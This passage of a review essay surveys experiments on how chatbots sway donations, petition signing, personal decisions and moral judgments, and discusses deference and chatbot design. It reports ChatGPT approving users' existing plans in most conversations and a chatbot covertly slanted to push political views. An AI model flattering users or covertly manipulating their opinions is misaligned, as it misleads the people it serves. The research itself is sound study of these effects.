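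### Sharing £97 with a charity

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. If a participant won, the researchers would divide the money as that person had chosen. They randomly assigned people to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, to discuss it with another participant, or to decide without advice. They truthfully told everyone whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The final sample was 572 people, of whom 423 made a decision and the rest served as advisers.

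| Adviser | People deciding | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 144 | £25.80 |
| Another participant | 150 | £28.30 |
| None | 129 | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. But the experiment could only have detected fairly large ones. The reported test statistics imply a standard error of about £2.90 for the difference between the ChatGPT group and the group without advice. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 standard errors, so

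smallest reliably detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × £2.90 ≈ £8

That is about a quarter of what people gave without advice, and an effect of £3 or £4 could easily have gone unnoticed. A rough 95% confidence interval for ChatGPT's effect runs from a £10 decrease to a £1 increase. So talking to ChatGPT probably didn't make people much more generous, but it could have made them noticeably less generous.

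People nevertheless rated ChatGPT as much more rational (d = 0.98), trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers. But those advisers were ordinary participants who wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. More than a third of the people they advised didn't believe they were talking to a human, although most of the results were the same among those who did. The comparison was with strangers typing a few lines, which is a much lower standard than Appiah's column.

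Maier and colleagues suggest that donations didn't differ because the advice hardly differed. ChatGPT named an amount in 64% of its conversations, averaging £36.70, while the human advisers named one in 33% of theirs, averaging £35.90. Yet when the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

In conversation, ChatGPT seems to have adapted its advice to each person. By the researchers' count, it affirmed what the person planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged the plan. An adviser that starts from someone's plan and approves of it will rarely change the plan, however wise the adviser seems. People in both advice groups had named a provisional amount beforehand, and that amount very strongly predicted the final one.

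This also shows that a model's answer to a test question may reveal little about the advice it gives. A researcher who only asked ChatGPT how to split the money would have concluded that it advises everyone to give everything away.

### A chatbot told to raise money

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a very different result in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 people chatted with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 1,019 with professional canvassers, and 341 with an AI about a neutral topic.

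The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. They earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. Claude was more than three times as effective, though the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is more certain, with a margin of error of about 3.4 pence.

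The canvassers had to communicate by text, and the software didn't let them paste prepared answers. They might have done better on a doorstep, where donors can see them and find it harder to leave. The experiment shows that Claude is a better fundraiser than professionals in typed conversations with strangers.

### Adviser or fundraiser

ChatGPT had no detectable effect on donations in the £97 experiment, and the experiment's small size can't explain that result. If ChatGPT had raised donations by the same share of the money as Claude did, the increase would have been about £21, and Maier and colleagues could reliably detect an increase as small as £8.

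The most likely explanation is that the two chatbots had different jobs. ChatGPT's instructions described the decision and asked it to stay on topic, but didn't favour any outcome, so it helped people carry out their plans. Claude was told to persuade people to donate by giving concrete facts about what each donation achieves.

Research on political opinions supports this explanation. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models shifted people's views when researchers told the models to argue for a side. Models without that instruction had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect of interest, which the researchers had set in advance.

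In the conspiracy dialogues, Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot told only to inform people did as well as one told to persuade them. But accurate facts about a false theory nearly all count against it, so an informative chatbot pushes people away from the theory even without instructions to do so. Facts about malaria nets don't settle how much of £97 a person may keep. A chatbot's instructions probably matter more on a question like that, because they determine which considerations it raises and how hard it presses them.

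The amounts of money may also matter. A little encouragement could be enough to get someone to give away 50 pence, whereas giving away £50 might mean going without something. But the £97 was only a possible lottery prize, and people may be freer with money they don't expect to receive. The experiments also used different models and charities. Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to an adviser or a fundraiser for the same decision, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

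A fundraising chatbot might also be less effective if people knew its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive on UK policy issues. In the conspiracy dialogues, though, a similar disclosure made no clear difference.

### Changing minds and getting people to act

An earlier experiment suggests that chatbots don't always influence people's actions by changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults and had chatbots ask them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

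The conversations lasted about seven minutes. Compared with a neutral chat, they raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the second study, average support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect.

The researchers also compared eight strategies for getting people to sign. Packing the conversation with information about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, the smallest increase of the eight, though it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. Strategies that helped people plan exactly what to do, or led them from small commitments to larger ones, raised signing by about 21 points. Across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first study, the effect on support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it (r = 0.05).

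That correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only 15 combinations the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55. It also compares strategies rather than people, so it doesn't show whether the individuals who changed their minds were the ones who signed. The difference between strategies is more convincing, as is the researchers' finding that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already had.

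Much the same could happen with moral advice. A woman may already believe she should visit her father more often, and a chatbot could get her to go by asking which day suits her. Her conduct would change while her moral judgment stayed the same, so an experiment that measured only judgments would show no effect. Advice could also change someone's judgment without changing their conduct, for example if a chatbot persuades them that eating meat is wrong and they still eat it later that day.

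### Following advice at home

People seem quite willing to act on a chatbot's advice in their own lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a comparison group talked with it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and said whether they had followed the advice.

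In the groups that discussed a personal problem, 75.6% of participants said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, which is the figure people often quote. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, since GPT-4o offers suggestions even in casual conversation. Discussing a personal problem therefore raised the share by 16 percentage points.

Both numbers depend on what participants remembered and were willing to report, and some may have wanted to seem cooperative. Others may have followed advice to do what they were going to do anyway, such as seeing a doctor about a bad knee. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the study can't show how many would have done the same without one.

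Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% still reported following the advice, and people followed high-stakes suggestions about as often as low-stakes ones. They followed advice slightly more often when GPT-4o had access to their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6%). Religious believers were more likely to follow the advice, and Zheng and colleagues found that they also ask chatbots for moral advice more often, so chatbots' moral influence may be concentrated among them.

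The advice did not make people measurably happier. Luettgau and colleagues combined several questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 on the standardized scale, with a margin of error of about 0.05, so any lasting benefit over discussing hobbies must have been very small.

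People who said they had followed the advice improved more than people who said they hadn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, and people chose whether to follow the advice. Someone with the energy to act on a suggestion may have been about to feel better anyway.

Well-being is also a poor test of moral advice. A man who confesses to his wife that he has gambled away their savings may have done the right thing and still feel dreadful three weeks later. The study also covered personal advice in general. Many questions about relationships have a moral side, but the results don't show how often people acted on a chatbot's view of what was right.

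### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most of these studies give people one conversation on a set topic. Outside a study, people use the same chatbot for months, mainly for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could gradually change opinions during such use.

The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

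Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

The chatbot could argue only when the topic arose, and someone who spends eight weeks asking about recipes and spreadsheets rarely raises it. The open conversation was about the policy from beginning to end. It also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade. The experiment therefore does not show that people can resist covert persuasion. It is best read as an estimate of the effect of a company slipping a political slant into an everyday chatbot, which was very small on this issue.

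Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had already noted in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that to be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Researchers who pay people to sit through a conversation ensure that they receive the message.

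Others have drawn similar conclusions from the lack of visible effects outside studies. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in experiments, we should be able to see its effects by now, and we can't. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The absence of visible effects is fairly weak evidence, since a shift of a point or two in public opinion would be hard to trace to chatbots.

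This reassurance applies less well to moral advice. People who ask a chatbot whether they were wrong to leave a sister off the guest list have raised the subject themselves and want an answer, so the chatbot already has their attention. However, it is less likely to be designed to push a particular view. It will normally resemble the adviser in the £97 experiment, which mostly approved of what people already planned to do.

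### How quickly the effects fade

Persuasion on political issues fades considerably within weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that argued for positions on UK politics. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

Other studies by the team that ran the Save the Children experiment compared how well AI, debaters, canvassers and ordinary people persuaded participants on policy issues. When 2,782 of the participants rated the same issues again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, so about 14% remained. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero. These follow-ups were not part of the original plan, but they are among the longest available for conversations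 with AI.

About four and a half months after the conversation, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to give. This was a new decision, so they could not simply repeat an old answer. People who had talked to Claude or to a canvasser no longer gave detectably more than the comparison group.

The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, less than 1% would be left after six months, but 14% was still there after a median of 10 months. The comparison is loose because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different models.

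The rate of fading also limits how much repeated conversations could add up to. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by s points, and that a fraction k of the total is left by the time of the next one. After many conversations, the total shift approaches

s / (1 − k)

If one conversation a month moves someone by 5 points and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next one, the total levels off at 5 / 0.6, or about 8 points. If the conversations are weekly and 80% remains, it levels off at 25 points. In theory, frequent use could therefore matter much more than any one conversation.

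The formula assumes that every conversation has the same effect, which is doubtful. An argument for a policy probably has less effect the tenth time a person hears it than the first. The formula also assumes that the chatbot always argues for the same side. If it contradicts itself from week to week, as ChatGPT did on the trolley problem in 2022, the shifts will partly cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

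### From policy opinions to moral judgments

Results from political experiments can't be assumed to hold for moral judgments, because the persuasion may work differently. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. Across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders, the average number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than champion debaters who had trained against it.

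An adviser can cite many facts on a question about housing or tax but hardly any on the bridge case, where participants followed ChatGPT's advice about equally often whether or not it came with arguments. An AI may therefore have little advantage over a person on a purely moral question. This would fit the experiments of Landes and colleagues, who found human and AI advisers equally persuasive when both gave the same moral arguments.

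It is also hard to say whether moral shifts fade faster or more slowly than political ones. More than half of the effects of Lyu and colleagues' moral dialogues remained after two weeks, which is consistent with the figure of about 40% after a month for political shifts. But reductions in conspiracy belief barely faded over two months, so the type of belief evidently matters. Someone who changes their mind about immigration will soon hear the other side from the news, their party and their friends. Someone who decides it is acceptable to break a promise to an uncle may never discuss it with anybody. That could preserve the new judgment, or the person might forget it and fall back on old habits.

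Chatbots may also be better at weakening people's views than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a chatbot that tried to do one or the other with people's political views. The chatbot made people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. If moral judgments behave the same way, a chatbot that challenges its users would affect them more than one that agrees with them. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests the same, since an approving chatbot left people no more certain than a neutral one did.

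Some of the political findings probably carry over to moral judgments. The small effect that remained after ten months is unlikely to be mere compliance, so at least some people probably changed their minds. It would be surprising if people could change their minds in this way about tax but never about lying.

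## What the experiments imply for moral reflection

A chatbot's advice can shift people's moral judgments, and some of the shifts have lasted two weeks. It is less clear whether the people who shifted had reflected on the question or had just followed the advice. Sceptics argue that a judgment can't rest on reasons if the opposite advice would have reversed it. Others take the fact that the shifts lasted as a sign that people made the new views their own, or point to experiments in which arguments changed moral judgments.

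### If the advice had gone the other way

In the bridge case, 63% of participants approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT recommended it, compared with 25% when it recommended against it. If the advice never moved anyone in the opposite direction, 25% would have approved and 37% would have disapproved whatever ChatGPT said, and the other 38% would have followed its recommendation. The true share of followers is probably smaller because of how the researchers excluded participants. Since everyone judged the same case, the followers' verdicts seem to have depended on which screenshot they happened to get, not on the reasons for or against pushing.

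This argument doesn't account for the different reasons the two groups read, since one group read a case for the sacrifice and the other a case against it. A juror might convict after hearing only the prosecution and acquit after hearing only the defence, but that wouldn't show that the juror ignores evidence. Each of ChatGPT's answers may likewise have contained a real reason, and either reason could fairly settle the question for someone almost evenly torn between saving five people and not killing one.

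The reply holds only if the arguments persuaded people, but in the trolley follow-up ChatGPT's advice was about as persuasive without them. A defender could still say that people supplied their own reasons, or that absurd reasons put people off in the laptop experiment.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving every participant both arguments and randomly varying only the recommendation at the end. If the gap between the groups disappeared, the original gap probably came from people hearing only one side. If most of it remained, the recommendation itself must have moved them, because everyone would have read the same reasons. The researchers could also ask beforehand how torn each person felt. If the advice sways only people who are torn, few of those who began with a firm view should reverse their verdicts.

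Even if the recommendation alone changed people's judgments, those judgments could still depend on reasons. A child who learns from a teacher that Canberra is the capital of Australia would have believed it was Sydney if the teacher had said so. We still say that the child knows the answer, because a competent teacher wouldn't have said Sydney. But in December 2022 ChatGPT gave conflicting answers to rewordings of the same question, so people who followed its verdict without weighing the arguments were relying on something close to chance. This is a good objection to following that chatbot, but not to following an adviser whose verdicts depend on the reasons.

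### Does a lasting shift have to be genuine?

Lyu and colleagues argue that a temporary shift is hard to distinguish from compliance, while one that lasts suggests internalization. But research on choice blindness, which is people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice for another, shows that a lasting shift is not necessarily a genuine revision.

In the original choice-blindness experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes showed them the other face as the one they had picked. Many didn't notice and went on to explain why they preferred it. The same research group later reversed people's answers to questions about moral issues, and participants accepted more than half of the reversed answers as their own. But the researchers revealed the trick soon afterwards, so they couldn't see whether it had any lasting effect.

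Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, delayed the disclosure. In two experiments in Sweden, with 140 and 232 people, participants used a tablet to rate 12 political statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree), including one that control of schools should move from local councils to the state. Each participant and an experimenter then went through four of the answers. The software had secretly moved two of these across the midpoint, so someone who had answered 20 might see 70.

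Half of the participants only read out and confirmed their answers, while the other half also explained them. Everyone could correct an answer that looked wrong. Participants accepted 52% of the false answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They rated the same statements again a few minutes later and about a week later, on paper.

The table shows how far people moved towards the false answers they had accepted, estimated from both experiments together.

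| Task | Minutes later | A week later | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the answer | 20 points | 10 points | 54% |
| Confirm and explain it | 30 points | 20 points | 67% |

These percentages are not far below the 59% and 74% retained after Lyu and colleagues' dialogues, though the shifts from those dialogues had twice as long to fade.

The table covers only the answers people accepted, and they were more likely to accept a false answer when they had felt unsure of the original. A fairer comparison uses all the altered answers, including the ones people corrected, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. After a few minutes, ratings of the altered statements had moved, on average, about 12 or 13 points further than ratings of the unaltered ones. A week later, a smaller difference remained, about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

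Strandberg and colleagues conclude that explaining a false answer makes its effect last. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the false ones. The false answers they left uncorrected may have concerned issues they cared less about. Across all the altered answers, explaining increased the shift by only about 3 points, which could be due to chance. Among people who accepted a false answer, those who talked about it for longer did not shift detectably more.

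The experimenters never argued for the new position, and half of the participants only had to confirm it. The shift began with participants' false belief about what they had said a few minutes earlier, and part of the shift remained a week later. Participants thought the view was their own, so they weren't complying. A view can therefore last and feel like one's own even if no reason in its favour led to it.

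Strandberg and colleagues object to calling these participants irrational. If I believe that I agreed with a policy ten minutes ago, that is some evidence of what I think about it, and it makes sense to take it into account. This is a fair defence of the participants, but the shift still isn't a response to the policy's merits. If I said that pushing the stranger is wrong, that may be evidence that I believe it, but my saying so wouldn't make it wrong.

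The reasons that support a view can also differ from what first led someone to it. Someone defending a false answer about schools might think of an argument they had never considered and still find it convincing after learning of the trick. The same could happen to someone who first accepts a chatbot's verdict on trust. Researchers could test this by telling people, after their judgments shift, that a computer had picked the direction of the advice at random, and then asking them again. People who had accepted the reasons should mostly keep their new judgment, and people who had relied on the recommendation should mostly give it up.

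A shift that fades was not necessarily superficial, since a person can find an argument convincing and forget it within a month. Durability is good evidence against mere compliance, and measuring it shows how long a chatbot's influence could matter in practice, but it doesn't explain why a person holds a view.

### Can arguments change moral judgments?

The shifts can be genuine only if people sometimes revise their moral judgments because of reasons. A 2012 experiment by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene suggests that they do. It used a story about a brother and sister who have sex once without harm, which Haidt had told to illustrate post hoc rationalization. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that the aversion to incest evolved as protection against birth defects, a danger that contraception had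 removed in this case. The weak one was that the siblings had added to the love in the world.

In *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a Czech replication, Sýkora, Herec and colleagues report that the original study had 142 participants from Harvard's volunteer pool. Some participants gave their verdict at once and others had to wait two minutes. The quality of the argument made a difference only to people who had time to think. The effect was small. The combination of argument and waiting time accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.04).

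The replication found no such effect among 347 students in Brno, who rated the siblings' behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

| Time to think | Weak argument | Strong argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.37 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| Two minutes | 2.23 | 2.37 | 0.14 |

*Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), which takes its title from the original paper, adds a second replication with 717 students. The strong argument had a very small advantage in this one, but again the extra time to think made no difference. Together the replications had more than seven times as many participants as the original, so two minutes of thought probably doesn't have the general effect that Paxton and colleagues reported.

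The replications don't show that moral arguments never work, because incest may be a subject on which few people will change their minds. About 35% of the students in the first replication chose the lowest rating on the scale, and Sýkora and colleagues note that their sample condemned the siblings much more than the American sample did.

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a dilemma, read reasons for their choice, reasons against it or both, and then chose again. Reasons against the choice changed more minds than reasons for it, but the effects were consistently small, and most people kept their first decision whatever they read.

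Ahmadi (2019), in *Ineffectiveness of Rational Reasons in Changing Moral Decisions*, repeated the procedure with 765 people in and around Tehran, using one of the same dilemmas, about whether to smother a baby. After reading seven reasons for their choice, 2% of participants changed it, compared with 7% after seven reasons against it and 5% after all 14. The gap between opposing and supporting reasons was therefore about 5 percentage points, whereas ChatGPT's advice produced a gap of 38 points in the bridge case.

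One likely explanation for the difference is that Ahmadi's participants had already committed to an answer, while the trolley participants read the advice before giving one. The trolley participants also got a recommendation, not just a list of considerations. A choice between two options can't show that someone has become less sure. Ahmadi adds that participants had to choose again immediately, and changing their minds may take longer.

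Stanley and colleagues partly blame bias, because participants rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably than the reasons against it. But unbiased people could give the same ratings. Someone who thinks killing is almost never justified will refuse to smother the baby and will also rate the reasons against killing highly. Those ratings would reflect the values that led to the choice rather than an attempt to defend it.

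People's judgments also change without any advice, and reasons don't seem to explain most of those changes. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people about the same dilemmas week after week, few of the changes came from participants who said they had thought more about a case or discussed it with someone. People who scored higher on tests of reflective thinking were no more or less likely to change their answers.

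Reasons had more effect in studies that asked people to do more than read a list. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* found that people gave more weight to moral norms after thinking about their reasons. The effect was fairly specific because, as PsyPost notes, they gave no more or less weight to consequences and were no more inclined towards inaction. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* compared students on a moral philosophy course with students on other courses and found changes in their views on issues such as abortion and eating meat.

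Reasons can probably change people's moral judgments, but a few minutes of reading rarely leads people to reverse a verdict they have already given. This makes the trolley results look less like reflection, because seven written reasons moved so few people that a short paragraph from ChatGPT is unlikely to have moved as many as it did by argument alone.

### Taking a moral view on another's word

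If people were following ChatGPT's recommendation and not its arguments, they may have been deferring to it. Many philosophers think deferring to others about morality is different from deferring to doctors about medicine or to mechanics about brakes, which most of us do, usually without criticism.

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). A friend she knows to be reliable tells her that it is wrong, and she believes this without looking into why. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain in her own words why it is wrong and to reach the right verdict when the details of the case change. Eleanor couldn't say, for example, whether oysters are any different. If she gives up meat, she also won't be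 doing so for the reasons that make eating it wrong, and Hills thinks acting for the right reasons is part of being a good person.

David Enoch defends deferring to other people's moral judgment in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose someone has to decide whether to support a war and has a friend whose judgment about past wars has proved better than their own. Relying on the friend would make them less likely to support an unjust war. If they insist on working it out alone, they are risking other people's lives for the sake of their own understanding.

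The two positions are more compatible than they look. Eleanor could stop eating meat today because her friend tells her it is wrong, and try to understand why over the following weeks. Enoch seems right about urgent decisions that affect other people, and Hills seems right about what a person should eventually want.

But Enoch's argument makes deference reasonable only when the adviser is a better judge, and people need some way to tell. We can't check a moral adviser's record the way we check a weather forecaster's, but we can check whether the adviser contradicts itself, overlooks important facts or gives verdicts that look foolish later. The trolley participants could hardly check any of this from one screenshot. In the earlier experiments by Krügel and colleagues, people followed an algorithm trained on criminals' judgments about as readily as they followed an impartial human, and it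 isn't reasonable to defer to almost anyone in this way.

Hills's account also suggests that researchers should have people judge a new case, which would be a harder test than asking them to explain their new judgment. Explanations alone would not be enough, because participants in choice-blindness experiments readily explain views they never held. Strandberg and colleagues report that comparisons of those explanations with explanations of real answers found no differences in meaning or emotional tone.

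### Declining to advise, or giving both sides

Developers could train chatbots not to give moral advice. Krügel and colleagues doubt that this would work, because chatbots may fail to recognize a moral dilemma and many everyday decisions contain one. Someone who asks how to word a reference for a lazy but likeable colleague, for instance, is also asking a question about honesty, perhaps without noticing. A chatbot that declined all such requests would be fairly useless.

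A chatbot could instead set out the case for each side. This would partly answer the complaint about one-sided advice, because nobody's verdict would depend on which side's arguments they read. However, it might not change many minds, since only 5% of Ahmadi's participants changed their decision after reading reasons on both sides.

Balanced reasons can even make people more confident in the view they already hold. Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019), in *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, gave 3,001 Americans reasons about one of five political issues, such as fracking or animal testing. Many of those who kept their position became more confident in it after reading eight reasons for each side. Some of them may have been right to be more confident, if the other side's case was weaker than they had feared. But the result is discouraging for anyone who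 hopes that balance will make people more open-minded.

Balanced advice can also mislead. A chatbot that presented equally long cases for and against robbing a stranger would suggest that the question is open. Someone has to make a moral judgment about which questions should be presented with two sides.

### Questions instead of answers

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed another design in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). They objected to machines that decide for people and to machines that work out what a person should do from a list of that person's values, because in both cases the person does little thinking. Their assistant would question users as Socrates did, asking what they mean by a word such as "fair". It would also point out contradictions, check factual claims and mention objections from different ethical theories, but leave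 the decision to the user.

This fits Hills's view well, since people who answer such questions practice the abilities that make up moral understanding. A man who asks whether he may hide a trust fund from his spouse would have to say what he would think if his spouse hid one from him. He might reach the same verdict an advice column would have given him, but he would be able to explain it and apply it the next time he considered keeping a secret.

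Questions can steer people too. The Hong Kong chatbot never said which way it was pushing, yet people's ratings shifted. A Socratic assistant that questions only one side of a person's view could be as one-sided as an adviser, and its bias would be harder to notice. The safest version would question users equally hard whichever side they took.

The challenging chatbot in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues was fairly close to a Socratic assistant, although challenging people is not the same as asking them Socratic questions. It left people less certain of their views than an approving chatbot did, which is an improvement only for those who were too certain before. People also tended to prefer the approving chatbot, so a company that built a Socratic assistant might lose users to an assistant that flatters them.

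To test Lara and Deckers's proposal directly, researchers could randomly assign people with a moral problem to a chatbot that advises, one that gives both sides, or one that only asks questions. A few weeks later, they could give everyone a new problem of the same kind to work through without a chatbot. Besides counting how many people changed their minds, they would need to measure how well people understand the reasons for their verdicts, because a good conversation may improve that understanding without changing the verdict.

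### Teaching users

Krügel and colleagues put more hope in educating users than in changing how chatbots are designed. They recommend digital literacy, so that people know how chatbots produce their answers, and ethical literacy, so that people have firm moral convictions of their own. They did not test either recommendation.

Warning labels had no reliable effect on the approving chatbot's influence, so short warnings about chatbots don't seem to do much. A course that lets people watch a chatbot contradict itself might work better.

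General reasoning skill may offer some protection. In the second choice-blindness experiment, people who did better on three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers corrected more of the altered answers, but people who were more involved in politics did not. Among those who missed the alterations, skill with the puzzles did not detectably reduce the shift. Noticing that someone has altered your answer is also easier than noticing that an argument is one-sided.

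It is uncertain whether ethical literacy would make people harder to sway. The philosophy course changed students' views, so learning ethics can make people more responsive to arguments, possibly including a chatbot's. Firm convictions would probably make people resist good advice as well as bad. Most people in the studies by Stanley and colleagues stuck to their first decision whatever reasons they read, which does not seem a good model for moral reflection.
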